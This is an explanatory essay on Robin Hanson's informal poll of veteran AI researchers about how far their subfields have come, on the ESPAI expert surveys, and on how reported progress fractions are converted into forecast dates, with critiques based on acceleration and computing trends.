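# Do AI researchers with twenty years of experience expect slow progress, and what does that imply for forecasts of rapid advance?

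## The argument from long experience and the terms needed to judge it

Estimates of when artificial intelligence (AI) will match human abilities range from a few years to several centuries. Nobody can check them yet, so anyone who needs a forecast has to decide whose judgement to trust. Veterans, researchers with about twenty years or more in AI or one of its subfields, are an obvious choice. The economist Robin Hanson, who had been an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, based a forecast on such experience in *AI Progress Estimate* (2012). He asked himself and a few others with twenty years in the field how far it had come, and inferred from the answers that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates of progress, and maybe many centuries. The research project AI Impacts noted in *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) that this contrasted with many other predictions.

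The argument matters most for rapid-advance forecasts, which give a large probability to human-level AI, or to the automation of AI research, within about ten years. The veterans' answers seem to mean that human-level AI is centuries away. If they do, a forecaster cannot accept them and also believe that it may well arrive within the decade.

### The argument in four steps

1. Ask veterans what share of the distance to human-level ability their subfield has covered in the last twenty years.
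2. Most of them name a small share. Hanson put it at 5 to 10 percent in the probability-related areas he knew best, and the colleagues he asked roughly agreed.
3. Assume that the subfield will go on at the same pace.
4. Conclude that human-level AI is far off, and doubt any rapid-advance forecast.

AI Impacts, in *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, credits Hanson with suggesting the method. A subfield that has covered 10 percent of the distance in twenty years would, at the same pace, need another 180 years to cover the rest. One that has covered 5 percent would need another 380. The resulting year is an implied date, meaning that the analyst calculates it and the veteran may never have named it.

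Hanson had some grounds for assuming a constant pace. He also asked about acceleration, and neither he nor the first colleagues he spoke to had noticed any. He thought one could even say that progress had slowed over thirty years, because Judea Pearl's 1988 book on probabilistic reasoning was such a big advance. But these observations only describe the past. A forecaster who extends the same pace for another century or two is adding an assumption, which the experienced researchers may or may not share.

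The argument also extrapolates from subfields to AI as a whole. Hanson suspected that 5 to 10 percent was typical and wanted someone to survey senior people in other areas. His rule was that they should judge a field as people conceived it twenty years ago. Otherwise, researchers can redraw its borders around whatever has since worked and find great progress. The borders of AI moved during his own career. When he presented a paper on probability at a leading AI conference in 1991, a questioner wondered how it could be AI, since it used maths. By 2012, AI researchers took such maths for granted.

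### Why it persuades

Researchers can report from memory how far their subfield has come since 1992, but to name the year in which machines will match people, they have to imagine systems that do not exist. Hanson made his own estimate just after a conference where the most impressive demonstration he saw was a program that wrote sentences about short videos. Human judges rated 26.7 percent of its video-sentence pairs true and 7.9 percent salient. He thought this was a real achievement, given how hard the problem is, but still far from what people can do.

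He describes the extrapolation as an "outside view calculation". Taking the outside view means forecasting from how similar cases went, as when a homeowner expects her new kitchen to run two months late because her neighbours' kitchens did. On the inside view, she would forecast from the details of her own project, adding up the days for the plumbing, tiling and wiring. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson applies the outside view to the field's history and finds that the AI boom at the time did not look different from earlier ones. Older veterans have an advantage here because anyone who entered AI in the mid-1980s watched the market for expert systems (programs that applied rules written down from human specialists) grow and then collapse within a few years.

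Hanson also reads the literature on innovation as showing that most innovation consists of many small steps, with occasional bigger ones. If progress is like that, and nobody has a good sense of how close the goal is, he sees good reason to think it is not, say, five years away.

This last piece of reasoning fits poorly with the fraction Hanson asks veterans to estimate. They have seen the progress so far, but the fraction also depends on work that nobody has done yet, and Hanson grants in the same conversation that there is no good sense of how much research remains. So a veteran who answers "5 percent" is combining her memory of past progress with an inside view of what is still missing. The outside view enters only when someone extends her answer into the future.

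### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

A handful of conversations cannot establish what veterans in general think. Much of the larger-scale evidence comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts and its collaborators ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. They write individually to researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that they keep the description of the topic vague so that people do not choose to take part because of their opinions. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) covers the 2016 round, in which 352 of the 1,634 authors contacted from two machine-learning conferences responded. The 2022 round drew 738 respondents, and the 2023 round, which expanded from two venues to six, drew 2,778. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the latest round. The organisers collected its answers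 in December 2024 and published them only in September 2026, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio.

The survey includes few veterans. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, gives five years as the median time that respondents had worked in their area. In 2023, researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69 percent as likely to reply as the average person on the list. Portfolio reports that the 2024 sample probably includes too few researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which the organisers take names. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, adds that expert surveys in general may over-represent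 researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential.

To date an event, each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of them receive fixed probabilities and say how many years must pass before the chance reaches 10, 50 and 90 percent. The other half receive fixed years and say how likely the event is within, for instance, 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes how the two sets become one forecast. The analysts fit a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points, which gives them that person's probability for every year in between. Then they average the curves:

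F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

Here Fᵢ(t) is respondent i's probability that the event has happened by year t, and n is the number of respondents. Newspapers usually quote the year when F(t) reaches 50 percent. Suppose three researchers give 90, 50 and 10 percent for 2050. The average is 50 percent, so 2050 becomes the group's date, although only one of the three gave 50 percent. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls.

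### Three questions that are easy to confuse

The ESPAI organisers ask separate questions about the fraction of the distance covered, the date of human-level AI and the dates of nearer milestones. People who quote the answers often conflate them.

The fraction question is how much of the distance to human-level ability a subfield has covered over a stated period. Hanson sets the period at twenty years. In the ESPAI version, respondents name the area they have worked in longest, state how long they have worked in it, and estimate how much of the gap has closed since they started. They also report whether progress was faster in the first or the second half of that time. The areas people name include both goals, such as speech recognition, and methods, such as reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards). Grace and colleagues note that a small number of very successful methods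 could automate every task while most other methods remained far from human level.

A date question is about when a capability will exist, or how probable it is by a given year. The ESPAI has two versions of this question for human-level AI. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. If machines could draft contracts and prove theorems but an electrician could still wire a house better, HLMI would not have arrived. Full automation of labour (FAOL) means that machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Surgery would count as automatable once machines could do all of a surgeon's work this way, even if hospitals still employed surgeons. In both versions, respondents are to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human,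 as in jury service.

A forecast date for HLMI cannot be used as a date for FAOL, because the survey questions differ. The two events seem almost the same, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. But only the HLMI question includes the assumption that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption. Respondents reach the FAOL question after dating the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after thinking of an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated.

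Milestone questions are date questions about much narrower achievements. The 2023 round included 39 such tasks, including folding laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-shop employee, replicating a machine-learning paper, and building a website that handles payments. A task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year, even if it chose not to. Many of the forecast dates fall within a few years, so they are useful for measuring calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70 percent chance, about seventy of them will happen. Nobody can measure calibration on HLMI alone, because it is a single event.

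The same person can seem to expect slow progress when answering one of these questions and fast progress when answering another. Suppose a roboticist reports in 2023 that her subfield has come 5 percent of the way in twenty years. At a constant pace, it would get all the way there in 2403. She nevertheless gives even odds of HLMI by 2060, because she expects the pace to pick up and thinks that methods from other areas will carry over into robotics. She also expects a laundry-folding robot by 2028, since folding shirts is a small part of what human hands can do. Her answers are consistent, because she never assumed a constant pace. Conversely, a specialist in an area where machines overtook people decades ago will report that it has come the whole way, and may still put HLMI in the next century.

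Hanson prefers fractions because he distrusts answers about dates. In the AI Impacts conversation, he argues against believing AI researchers who give fifty-year timescales, since people's answers change when someone rephrases the question, for example as "When will most people lose their jobs?" That is a fair complaint about date questions, but it does not establish that answers to the fraction question are any steadier.

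### What counts as experience

Time in field is the self-reported number of years a researcher has worked in a given AI area. It is the measure closest to Hanson's argument, because a person with twenty years in a subfield can remember both ends of the period. Seniority, the measure used in the 2016 survey's regression, is the number of years since a researcher started the PhD. Citation counts, the number of times other papers cite a researcher's work, measure prominence more than years of experience. Grace and colleagues compare respondents by time in field, PhD start and citations, but not by age.

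A researcher often counts as senior by one of these measures but not by another. By 2023, a physicist who began a PhD in 1995 and moved into machine learning in 2017 had twenty-eight years of seniority but six years in the field. A student who helps write one widely used paper can collect more citations in five years than a colleague in a small subfield does in thirty. Someone who starts a PhD at forty-five is junior despite their age. One AI Impacts table groups the 2023 respondents by whether they had 20 or more years in their current field, whether they had started a PhD by 2003, and whether they had at least 10,000 citations. A reader could call any of these groups "the senior researchers", but the groups would only partly overlap.

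A cohort is a set of researchers who entered the field in the same period, such as those who started in the early 1990s, after the collapse of the expert-systems market. Whichever measure is used, a single survey cannot separate the effect of cohort from the effect of time in the field, because the year of entry is the year of the survey minus the years in the field. If people with twenty years' experience answered differently from newcomers in 2023, the reason might be something they learned over twenty years of work, or it might equally be something about having learned AI in 2003.

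The group of researchers with twenty years of experience also changes over time. The first researchers Hanson asked had entered the field around 1992. A researcher who reaches twenty years in 2026 started in 2006, about six years before deep learning (training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data) began to take over much of the field, and has not yet seen an AI boom end.

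## What researchers with twenty years in a subfield told Robin Hanson

In August 2012 Hanson returned to the conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), which specialists in probability had founded to have somewhere to publish. He presented an algorithm for prediction markets, where people bet on future events. While listening to the other talks, he thought about how far the field had come in twenty-one years.

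AI researchers had long quarrelled over method. The "neats" wanted the field to rest on mathematics and theory, while the "scruffs" preferred to build whatever worked. By 2012 the neats had won, as Hanson preferred, and he doubted that even a perfect mix of theory and application would have made the field more than twice as fast. He had few complaints about the field's direction, so disagreement with it does not explain his estimate that AI had covered only 5 to 10 percent of the distance.

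### The question

Hanson asked "how far have we come in last twenty years", compared with "how far we have to go to reach human level abilities". If A is what the field could do twenty years ago, B what it can do now and C what people can do, the answer is the fraction

f = (B − A) / (C − A)

The distance starts at A, so anything the field achieved before then earns no credit. Suppose that people score 100 on some test of translation, and that the best program scored 50 in 1992 and 55 in 2012. The program has covered 5 of the 50 points that separated it from people, so f is 10 percent. (Read literally, Hanson's wording compares the progress with the distance still ahead, and not with the whole distance. For small fractions this hardly matters, since a tenth of the whole is a ninth of the rest.)

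Most subfields have no such test. One veteran may judge progress by how well the best system performs compared with a person, and another by how many hard problems remain unsolved. Hanson let them choose the measure, so two people with the same view of their field could give him different numbers.

Hanson defined the field by its borders of twenty years ago, but he didn't spell out this rule until October 2013, when he already had half a dozen answers. The rule excludes areas picked for their success, but it also excludes any area that hardly existed at the start of the period, even if much of AI's recent progress has happened there.

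### The answers

Over the next five years, Hanson put the question to people he met at the Singularity Summit, a conference on artificial general intelligence, a US National Science Foundation workshop and several private or closed meetings. He added their answers to his original post, the last in September 2017.

| Year added | Person | Subfield | Share of the distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace |
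|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A few UAI attendees | Probability-related areas | about 5–10% | none noticed |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | none noticed |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | none noticed |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | under 1% | no answer given |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | no answer given |
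| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | already past human level 20 years ago | no answer given |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | under 1% | faster |
| 2014 | Peter Norvig | Speech, translation, search | no figure | no answer given |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early visual processing in humans | about 5% | slower |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | slower |
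| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | no answer given |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | faster, only in the last 2–3 years |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Constraint satisfaction | at human level 20 years ago, now beyond it | no answer given |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | faster in the last 5 years |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | faster, only in the last 5 years |
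| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Human-understandable explanation | under 0.5% | no answer given |

Hanson suspected in 2012 that 5 to 10 percent would be the typical answer, and in this sample it was. Norvig gave no figure. Nine of the other fifteen answers fall in that range, and the median of the fifteen is 5 percent.

The estimates still vary widely. Cardie's figure for language is more than forty times Husfeldt's for explanation. The question doesn't apply to constraint satisfaction, where a program searches for values that meet many conditions at once (a school timetable without clashes, say). Kautz puts the starting point (A) equal to human ability (C), and Faltings puts it higher, so there was no distance left to cover.

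Some of the spread comes from differences between subfields, but people who worked on similar things also disagreed. Rossi, an expert in constraint reasoning, said 10 percent, while Faltings and Kautz thought machines had caught up with people in constraint satisfaction two decades earlier. Perhaps she was thinking of everything a person does with a scheduling problem, including working out the constraints, and they were thinking only of solving it once someone has written it down. Kautz's figure for language is half of Cardie's, although he answered two and a half years later and had noticed the pace pick up. The two probably had different ideas of human-level language ability, since the field is unlikely to have gone backwards in the meantime. If so, a single veteran's figure could easily be out by a factor of two.

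Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, declined to sum up his field's progress in one number. He told Hanson that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years, but that deeper question answering still had far to go. He said that at finding the facts or pages relevant to a query, machines had far surpassed people in recall (how much of the relevant material they find) and did pretty well on precision (how little irrelevant material comes with it). To give a single percentage, a language researcher would have to average over tasks like these, and the question doesn't specify how.

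### How many saw progress speed up

AI Impacts wrote in its summary of the survey that only one respondent, in the slowest-moving subfield, had observed acceleration. That was correct when the page first appeared in December 2014, because Dollar was then the only one. Three more people reported acceleration in 2015 and 2016. AI Impacts added them to its table but never changed the sentence, so anyone who quotes it today understates how many veterans saw their field speed up. (The table also gives Hall's answer as 1 percent, where Hanson had written less than 1 percent.)

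AI Impacts later counted four respondents who thought progress was getting faster, three who saw no change and two who thought it was slowing down. The other six did not answer, or perhaps Hanson never asked them. The count seems to treat the "few" UAI attendees as a single respondent. If each of them were counted separately, the "no change" group might well equal or outnumber the "faster" group.

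The dates of the answers are more informative than the totals. Everyone who noticed no change answered in 2012. Kelley, Kautz and Legault, the last three to comment on pace, all reported acceleration in the few years before they answered, which puts its start between about 2011 and 2013. People who answered in 2012 could hardly have noticed it yet. Nine answers from almost as many subfields cannot prove that AI as a whole changed pace around then, but they give little support to the idea that veterans saw steady progress throughout the survey.

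### The sample

Hanson's list covers about fifteen people he happened to meet, and he never meant it to be a proper survey. We don't know who else he asked, or whether people with a different view were less likely to answer. To his credit, he published the answers that did not fit his estimate along with those that did.

Hanson had also published his own figure before he asked most of them, and he does not say whether he mentioned it. Respondents who knew it would probably have given answers closer to 5 to 10 percent, which would have made the researchers seem to agree more than they did. This cannot fully explain the answers, because four people gave figures well outside that range.

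Mitchell and Shanahan, whom Hanson met at a Singularity Summit and a conference on artificial general intelligence, gave 5 and 10 percent. People who attend such events presumably take human-level AI more seriously than most, so the choice of events may have favoured optimists. If it did, the low figures are slightly more convincing.

Some of the answers are not about a subfield of AI. Meese researches early vision in humans, and it is hard to say what "human level" would mean for a science that studies humans. He gave one of the two reports of slowing progress. Boden had published *Artificial Intelligence and Natural Man* in 1977 and had far more than twenty years of experience, but she did not speak for a particular subfield. Leaving both out raises the median slightly, though it stays between 5 and 10 percent.

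A more serious problem is that nobody answered for machine learning as such, or for computer vision, while deep learning was spreading through the field. This probably makes the fractions too low and reports of acceleration too rare. AI Impacts found that 67 percent of those who answered the same kind of question in the 2016 ESPAI, which sampled machine-learning researchers, thought progress in their area was speeding up, against 44 percent of the nine in Hanson's survey. But a sample of only machine-learning researchers can err in the other direction. AI Impacts points out that it may leave out subfields that prove necessary for fully human-level abilities. Hanson's list includes two subfields that the 2016 respondents did not name, analogical reasoning and knowledge representation.

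A few more interviews would not have changed Hanson's median much. If he had also met six machine-learning researchers who each said 30 percent, it would have risen only to 10 percent. The main problem is that a median gives every subfield the same weight. If one area produces methods that the others can borrow, its progress is a better guide to the future of AI than the typical area's progress, and more interviews would not correct for that.

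### What Hanson made of the answers

Speaking about *The Age of Em*, his 2016 book on a world run by software copies of human brains, Hanson summarized the survey by saying that veterans typically answer 5 to 10 percent, with no noticeable acceleration, which at that rate means two to four centuries. This is firmer than the "at least a century" in his 2012 post and close to the later extrapolation by AI Impacts, which gave a median of 372 years from 2020. The percentages fairly summarize his list, but the claim about acceleration describes the 2012 answers and leaves out the four people who reported acceleration.

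The long estimate was important to the book's argument. Hanson expected brain emulation, the copying of a particular person's brain into software, to arrive within roughly a century. If ordinary AI takes two to four centuries, emulations come first and have time to build the society he describes, but that society may never exist if AI takes only a few decades.

Hanson defends the method most fully in his 2019 interview with AI Impacts. His defence rests on construal-level theory, the idea from psychology that people rely on simple theories and neglect messy details when they think about something distant and abstract, but see all the difficulties when they think about something close at hand. For example, he says, people are confident that they will have a happy marriage but much less sure that their present relationship will last through next week. He argues that a researcher will give the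 same confident, abstract kind of answer if asked when AI will arrive, but will remember every remaining obstacle if asked how far she has got with the problems she has worked on for twenty years.

This is a good reason to expect the two questions to produce different answers, but a weaker reason to believe the more pessimistic one. A researcher who has spent two decades on one set of obstacles may be right about how hard each of them is and still not foresee that a single new method will remove several at once. Hanson partly concedes this. He trusts the projection only if AI remains in a similar "regime", meaning the same kinds of problems, tools, people and incentives, and he says that past experience is not relevant if the regime changes. Three of his respondents had by then told him that something had changed in the previous few years, but he did not think it was a new regime. In the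 interview he said that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, was a jump in progress but no bigger than earlier jumps in the history of computing.

Robin Hanson still expects human-level AI to take a long time, despite the arrival of large language models, programs that learn to produce text from enormous amounts of it. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, a set of undated replies by six contributors on the Blaze Media site, he gives a median estimate of roughly 2150. He allows for wide uncertainty but is "pretty sure" that it will not come in the next thirty years, and says he would be happy to bet on that. In 1983, as a 25-year-old physics student, he read about dramatic AI demonstrations, concluded that machines must be getting close to human thinking, and left for Silicon Valley. He says similar demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950.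 He now prefers to look at how income is divided. Far more of the world's income goes to human workers than to machines, far more to machines than to computers, and far more to computers than to AI, whose share has been rising very slowly.

Hanson's new median of 2150 is about forty years earlier than 2192, the earliest date the 5-to-10-percent range gives when counting from 2012. He may not have become more optimistic about ordinary AI, however, because the new median covers human-level machines of any kind, including emulations, which he thinks are a little more likely than language models to get there first.

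In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, a 2023 post on his blog, Hanson comes at the question from population. He assumes that the rate of innovation is proportional to the size of the world economy, and that the economy will shrink once falling birth rates shrink the population. If an economy that halves every H years goes on shrinking for ever, its total future output is finite. An economy of the same starting size that doubles every D years produces that total in

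T = D × log₂(1 + H/D)

years. With D at 23.9 years, H at 60 and another thirty years of growth before the decline sets in, the world has about 73 years' worth of innovation left, measured at the growth rates it is used to. Other plausible values of H give between about 60 and 90. After that, innovation nearly stops, perhaps for centuries, unless human-level AI has arrived to replace the missing people.

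Neither of these later forecasts is based on the veterans' answers, and the second is hard to reconcile with them. If ordinary AI needed about two more centuries at its past pace, it would miss Hanson's deadline by more than a lifetime. He writes only that meeting the deadline will be "quite a challenge".

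## How a reported fraction becomes a date, and why veterans' dates come out later

The two to four centuries that Hanson draws from the veterans' answers come from a single division. A subfield that has covered a fraction f of the distance in t years would need t/f years for the whole distance at the same pace. It has already spent t of them, so the time still to go is

t/f − t = t(1 − f)/f

An answer of 20 percent over twenty years leaves 80 years, against 180 for 10 percent and 380 for 5 percent.

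A researcher who hesitates between 5 and 10 percent probably sees little difference between the two answers, yet her choice moves the implied date by two centuries. The same five-point change matters much less higher up the scale, where going from 50 to 55 percent shortens the wait from 20 years to about 16. Most of Hanson's respondents answered at the low end, where the formula magnifies small differences. The lowest answer he recorded, less than half a percent, implies a wait of more than 3,900 years.

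The estimate also depends on how the analyst combines the answers. If one veteran says 5 percent and another says 15, their average is 10 percent, which leaves 180 years. But the first answer implies 380 years and the second 113, and those average almost 250. AI Impacts reports medians, which largely avoids this problem and keeps a single answer of several thousand years from dominating the result. Its median for Hanson's list is 372 years from 2020, which matches an answer of 5 percent given in 2012 (380 years minus the eight that had passed).

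One of the two assumptions AI Impacts identifies behind such dates is a constant pace of progress. Suppose a veteran saw her subfield cover 2 percent of the distance in her first decade and 8 percent in her second. The formula uses only the 10 percent total and gives 180 more years. If she extended the second decade's pace, she would get about 112.

The other assumption is that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. Suppose five subfields need 20, 60, 180, 380 and 900 more years. The median is 180. If the first two are enough for a machine people would call generally intelligent, the wait is 60 years, and if all five are needed, it is 900. AI Impacts adds that some of the subfields that matter may not exist yet. Hanson thinks the median gives too early a date. He argues in *The Age of Em* that a broadly capable AI probably needs human-level ability in most subfields.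 In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, a post defending the book, he expects that to take even longer than the two to four centuries he gives the typical subfield.

### The 2016 answers by time in field

In the 2016 round of the ESPAI, 111 people answered the fraction question. Each looked back over their own time in the field, so t differs from person to person. If someone with six years in speech recognition put the progress at 15 percent, the whole distance would take 40 years at that rate. That leaves 34 years from 2016, or 30 from 2020. AI Impacts did this calculation for 107 of the 111, leaving out the four who said their area had already covered 100 percent or more, since there was no remaining distance to extrapolate.

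| Group | Respondents | Median years from 2020 | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the 2016 survey | 107 | 36 | 2056 |
| Under 10 years in field | 69 | 24 | 2044 |
| At least 10 years in field | 38 | 86 | 2106 |
| At least 20 years in field (also counted in the row above) | 8 | 142 | 2162 |
| Hanson's list | about 15 | 372 | 2392 |

AI Impacts made the breakdown because Hanson suggested it in a February 2020 email. He had only asked people with at least twenty years in a field, and wondered what would happen if the survey's sample were limited in the same way. Limiting it moved the implied date from 2056 to 2162, so experience seems to account for part of the difference between the two surveys, but not all of it, since 142 years is still well short of the 372 from Hanson's survey. The different mix of subfields may explain some of the rest.

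The figure of 142 years is too uncertain to quote as what veterans believe, because it rests on eight people. The median lies halfway between the fourth and fifth of their ranked answers, so two researchers effectively set it. At least one of the others gave an answer that implies more than a thousand years. Even if the eight were a random draw from all such veterans, an interval with a 93 percent chance of containing the true median would have to run from the second-lowest answer to the second-highest.

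The comparison at ten years of experience is more reliable, with groups of 38 and 69 people, and it also shows that researchers with longer careers gave answers that imply later dates. They did not necessarily expect those dates. When the organisers asked respondents directly for a date, the median answer to one version of the question was 2056 for the whole sample, which happens to match the implied date for all 107.

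Most respondents did not assume a constant pace either, as 67 percent saw progress speeding up. AI Impacts reports that a majority of every group held this view, however long its members had worked in the field.

### How a longer memory can delay the date

If progress is accelerating, time in the field alone can produce a gap like the one in the table. Suppose a subfield's ability doubles every five years, stands at 1 today, and has to reach 10 to match people. A newcomer who joined five years ago, when it stood at 0.5, has seen it rise by 0.1 a year. At that pace, the remaining 9 units will take 90 years. A veteran who joined twenty years ago, when it stood at one-sixteenth, has seen an average rise of about 0.047 a year. At that pace, the same 9 units will take 192 years.

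In fact ability reaches 10 in about 17 years, the time it takes to double three and a third times. Both researchers' dates are much too late, even though they agree about today's systems and the goal, and neither has misremembered anything. The veteran reports more progress than the newcomer, 9.4 percent of the distance against 5.3 percent, but her date is later because the slow early years pull down her average. Even someone who arrived more recently and extended this week's pace would be much too pessimistic, expecting to wait 65 years.

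The error disappears if both count doublings. The veteran has then seen four of the 7.3 doublings between her starting point and the goal, and the newcomer has seen one of 4.3.

| Time in field | Fraction covered, in units of ability | Years to go at that pace | Fraction covered, in doublings | Years to go at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5.3% | 90 | 23% | 17 |
| 10 years | 7.7% | 120 | 38% | 17 |
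| 20 years | 9.4% | 192 | 55% | 17 |

Respondents could choose their own scale, so a researcher who thinks her field has come about halfway and a colleague who thinks it has barely started might be describing the same progress.

The veteran's wait in this example is about twice the newcomer's, but in the 2016 answers it is about five times as long (146 years against 28, counted from the year of the survey). A steeper acceleration would widen the gap in the example. If nearly all the progress had come in the last five years, both researchers would report the same fraction, but the veteran would wait four times as long because she spreads that progress over twenty years and the newcomer over five. The real respondents' careers also varied within each group, so a factor of five is possible.

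Guessing could produce the same result. A respondent who cannot measure the distance may settle on a number that sounds sensible, such as 10 or 15 percent, whether she has been in the field for five years or twenty-five. The formula would then give later dates for longer careers. The 2016 medians are compatible with this. Someone with exactly twenty years in a field would match the veterans' median by answering 12 percent, and someone with exactly five years would match the median of those with under ten by answering 15 percent. If people answered this way, the gap would come from the arithmetic and not from the pace of AI.

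### Whether newcomers overrate recent progress

AI Impacts also raises the opposite possibility, that less experienced researchers overestimate progress. Suppose a subfield moves at a constant pace and needs 200 years to cover the whole distance. A veteran who started twenty years ago says 10 percent, which correctly implies a wait of 180 more years. A newcomer who started five years ago has seen slightly less than 3 percent of the distance that remained when she started. If an exciting few years lead her to say 10 percent as well, her answer implies a wait of 45 years.

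Newcomers could make this mistake without exaggerating what their systems can do, by placing the goal too close. *The AI Progress Paradox*, an essay on why the goal seems to recede, describes how people learn from success with image recognition, essay writing or the bar exam that "human-level AI" involves much more than they thought. If a researcher thinks her field has moved 10 units in twenty years towards a goal at 100, the formula gives another 180 years. If she then learns that the goal is at 200, her 10 percent becomes 5 and the wait becomes 380 years, though her opinion of the past twenty years has not changed. Someone who has been through this several times may place the goal further away to begin with.

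Both explanations fit the table, and the reports of acceleration from 67 percent of respondents do not show which is right. AI Impacts counts these reports as some evidence that most of the progress is recent, but people who overrate the latest results, including veterans, would also report acceleration.

The most useful step would be to ask everyone about the same period. If veterans and newcomers both estimated how much of the distance their field had covered in the last five years, the length of their careers would no longer affect the calculation. Similar answers would mean that the gap came from averaging over different periods, or from people giving the same number for any period. Lower answers from the veterans would mean that they judge recent progress differently. To learn which group is right, the organisers could ask those who had five years in the field in 2016 about 2011 to 2016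 again. If most of them now give a lower estimate, they probably overrated that period when they were new.

Records of what AI systems could do at each date provide a check that does not depend on anyone's memory. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems. They assumed that a model's score depends on the difference between its capability and the test's difficulty, and estimated both on a single scale. They then fitted a line with one bend to the best models and found that the growth in capability nearly doubled in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of running estimates from a research institute, also shows faster progress. Epoch's capability index has risen by 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models (which work through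 a problem at length before answering) appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without this ability. The index uses the same method as the paper, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be.

So some measurements support researchers who joined the field recently and think it has sped up. But when Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated histories with no acceleration, it falsely detected acceleration 38 percent of the time on average. Their data are also too recent to show who was right in 2016, and the scale has no mark for human level, so nobody can use it to check a reported fraction directly.

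### The computing that a constant pace would need

Mark Xu, drawing on interviews with Carl Shulman, objects that a constant pace in AI has depended on the growth of computing power, which was not constant. Hanson received a draft of the critique but did not respond.

They begin with the example of someone who deposits $1 in a savings account at 10 percent interest and wants to know when she will have $10 billion. It will take about 241 years. After 217 years she has $1 billion, a tenth of the goal. If she then assumes that her money grows by the same number of dollars each year, she will estimate a total of 2,174 years, nine times the actual figure, although she has only 24 years left to wait. On a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold increase counts as an equal step, she is a tenth of the way when she has $10. She reaches $10 after 24 years, so she would estimate a total of 240 years,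 which is close to the correct answer.

Xu and Shulman then work out how much computing another 372 years of business as usual would involve. Training a model means adjusting it to fit large amounts of data, which takes an enormous number of calculations. They assume that the price of computation keeps falling tenfold every 7.7 years, and that spending on the largest training run grows with the world economy at 3.5 percent a year. By the end of the period, a dollar buys 10⁴⁸ times as much computation and developers spend about 10⁵ times as many dollars, so the largest training run has grown by a factor of about 10⁵³. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, the most advanced when they wrote, took about 10²³ operations to train, so its successor in 2392 would take about 10⁷⁶.

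Xu and Shulman acknowledge that this exceeds physical limits. It is vastly more computation than went into the evolution of human intelligence, and all the energy that has ever reached the Earth could not power it on ordinary irreversible hardware, which erases information as it works. Since evolution produced human intelligence with much less computation and without a designer, they conclude that human-level AI cannot need so much. The reported fractions must therefore rise faster as computing grows, with most of the increase coming near the end.

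The 142-year figure implies about 10⁴³ operations. They find this more defensible but still extremely high, since it would mean that engineers had to match the scale of evolution and gained little from deliberate design.

Their best example of late progress is the evolution of human intelligence. Chimpanzees appeared after more than 99 percent of the time that evolution took to produce humans, and after more than 90 percent of the growth in brain size. Yet most researchers would probably judge an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities to be well under 90 percent of the way to human level. A veteran who had watched intelligence evolve could have answered "5 percent" until very late in the process.

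This is a strong argument against taking the 372 years literally, but it is much less useful for finding the right date. If progress comes late, a low fraction today is compatible with human-level AI in ten years or in eighty, depending on how much more computing human-level AI takes. Xu and Shulman also warn against relying on the shorter implied dates, because progress could continue at the recent pace for several decades only if spending kept growing rapidly throughout, which they consider impossible.

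### Whether computing is the bottleneck

The objection fails if computing isn't what limits AI progress. Perhaps nobody would know how to build a human-level AI even with unlimited computers. Progress would then depend on how quickly researchers came up with new ideas, and the absurd amount of hardware available by 2392 would not matter.

For language models, the evidence suggests that the contributions of ideas and computing are hard to separate. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models, removed improvements one at a time, and measured how much extra computing each model needed to do as well as before. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the computing needed by less than a factor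 of ten. From the literature, they estimated that other innovations would reduce it by less than another factor of ten at this small scale.

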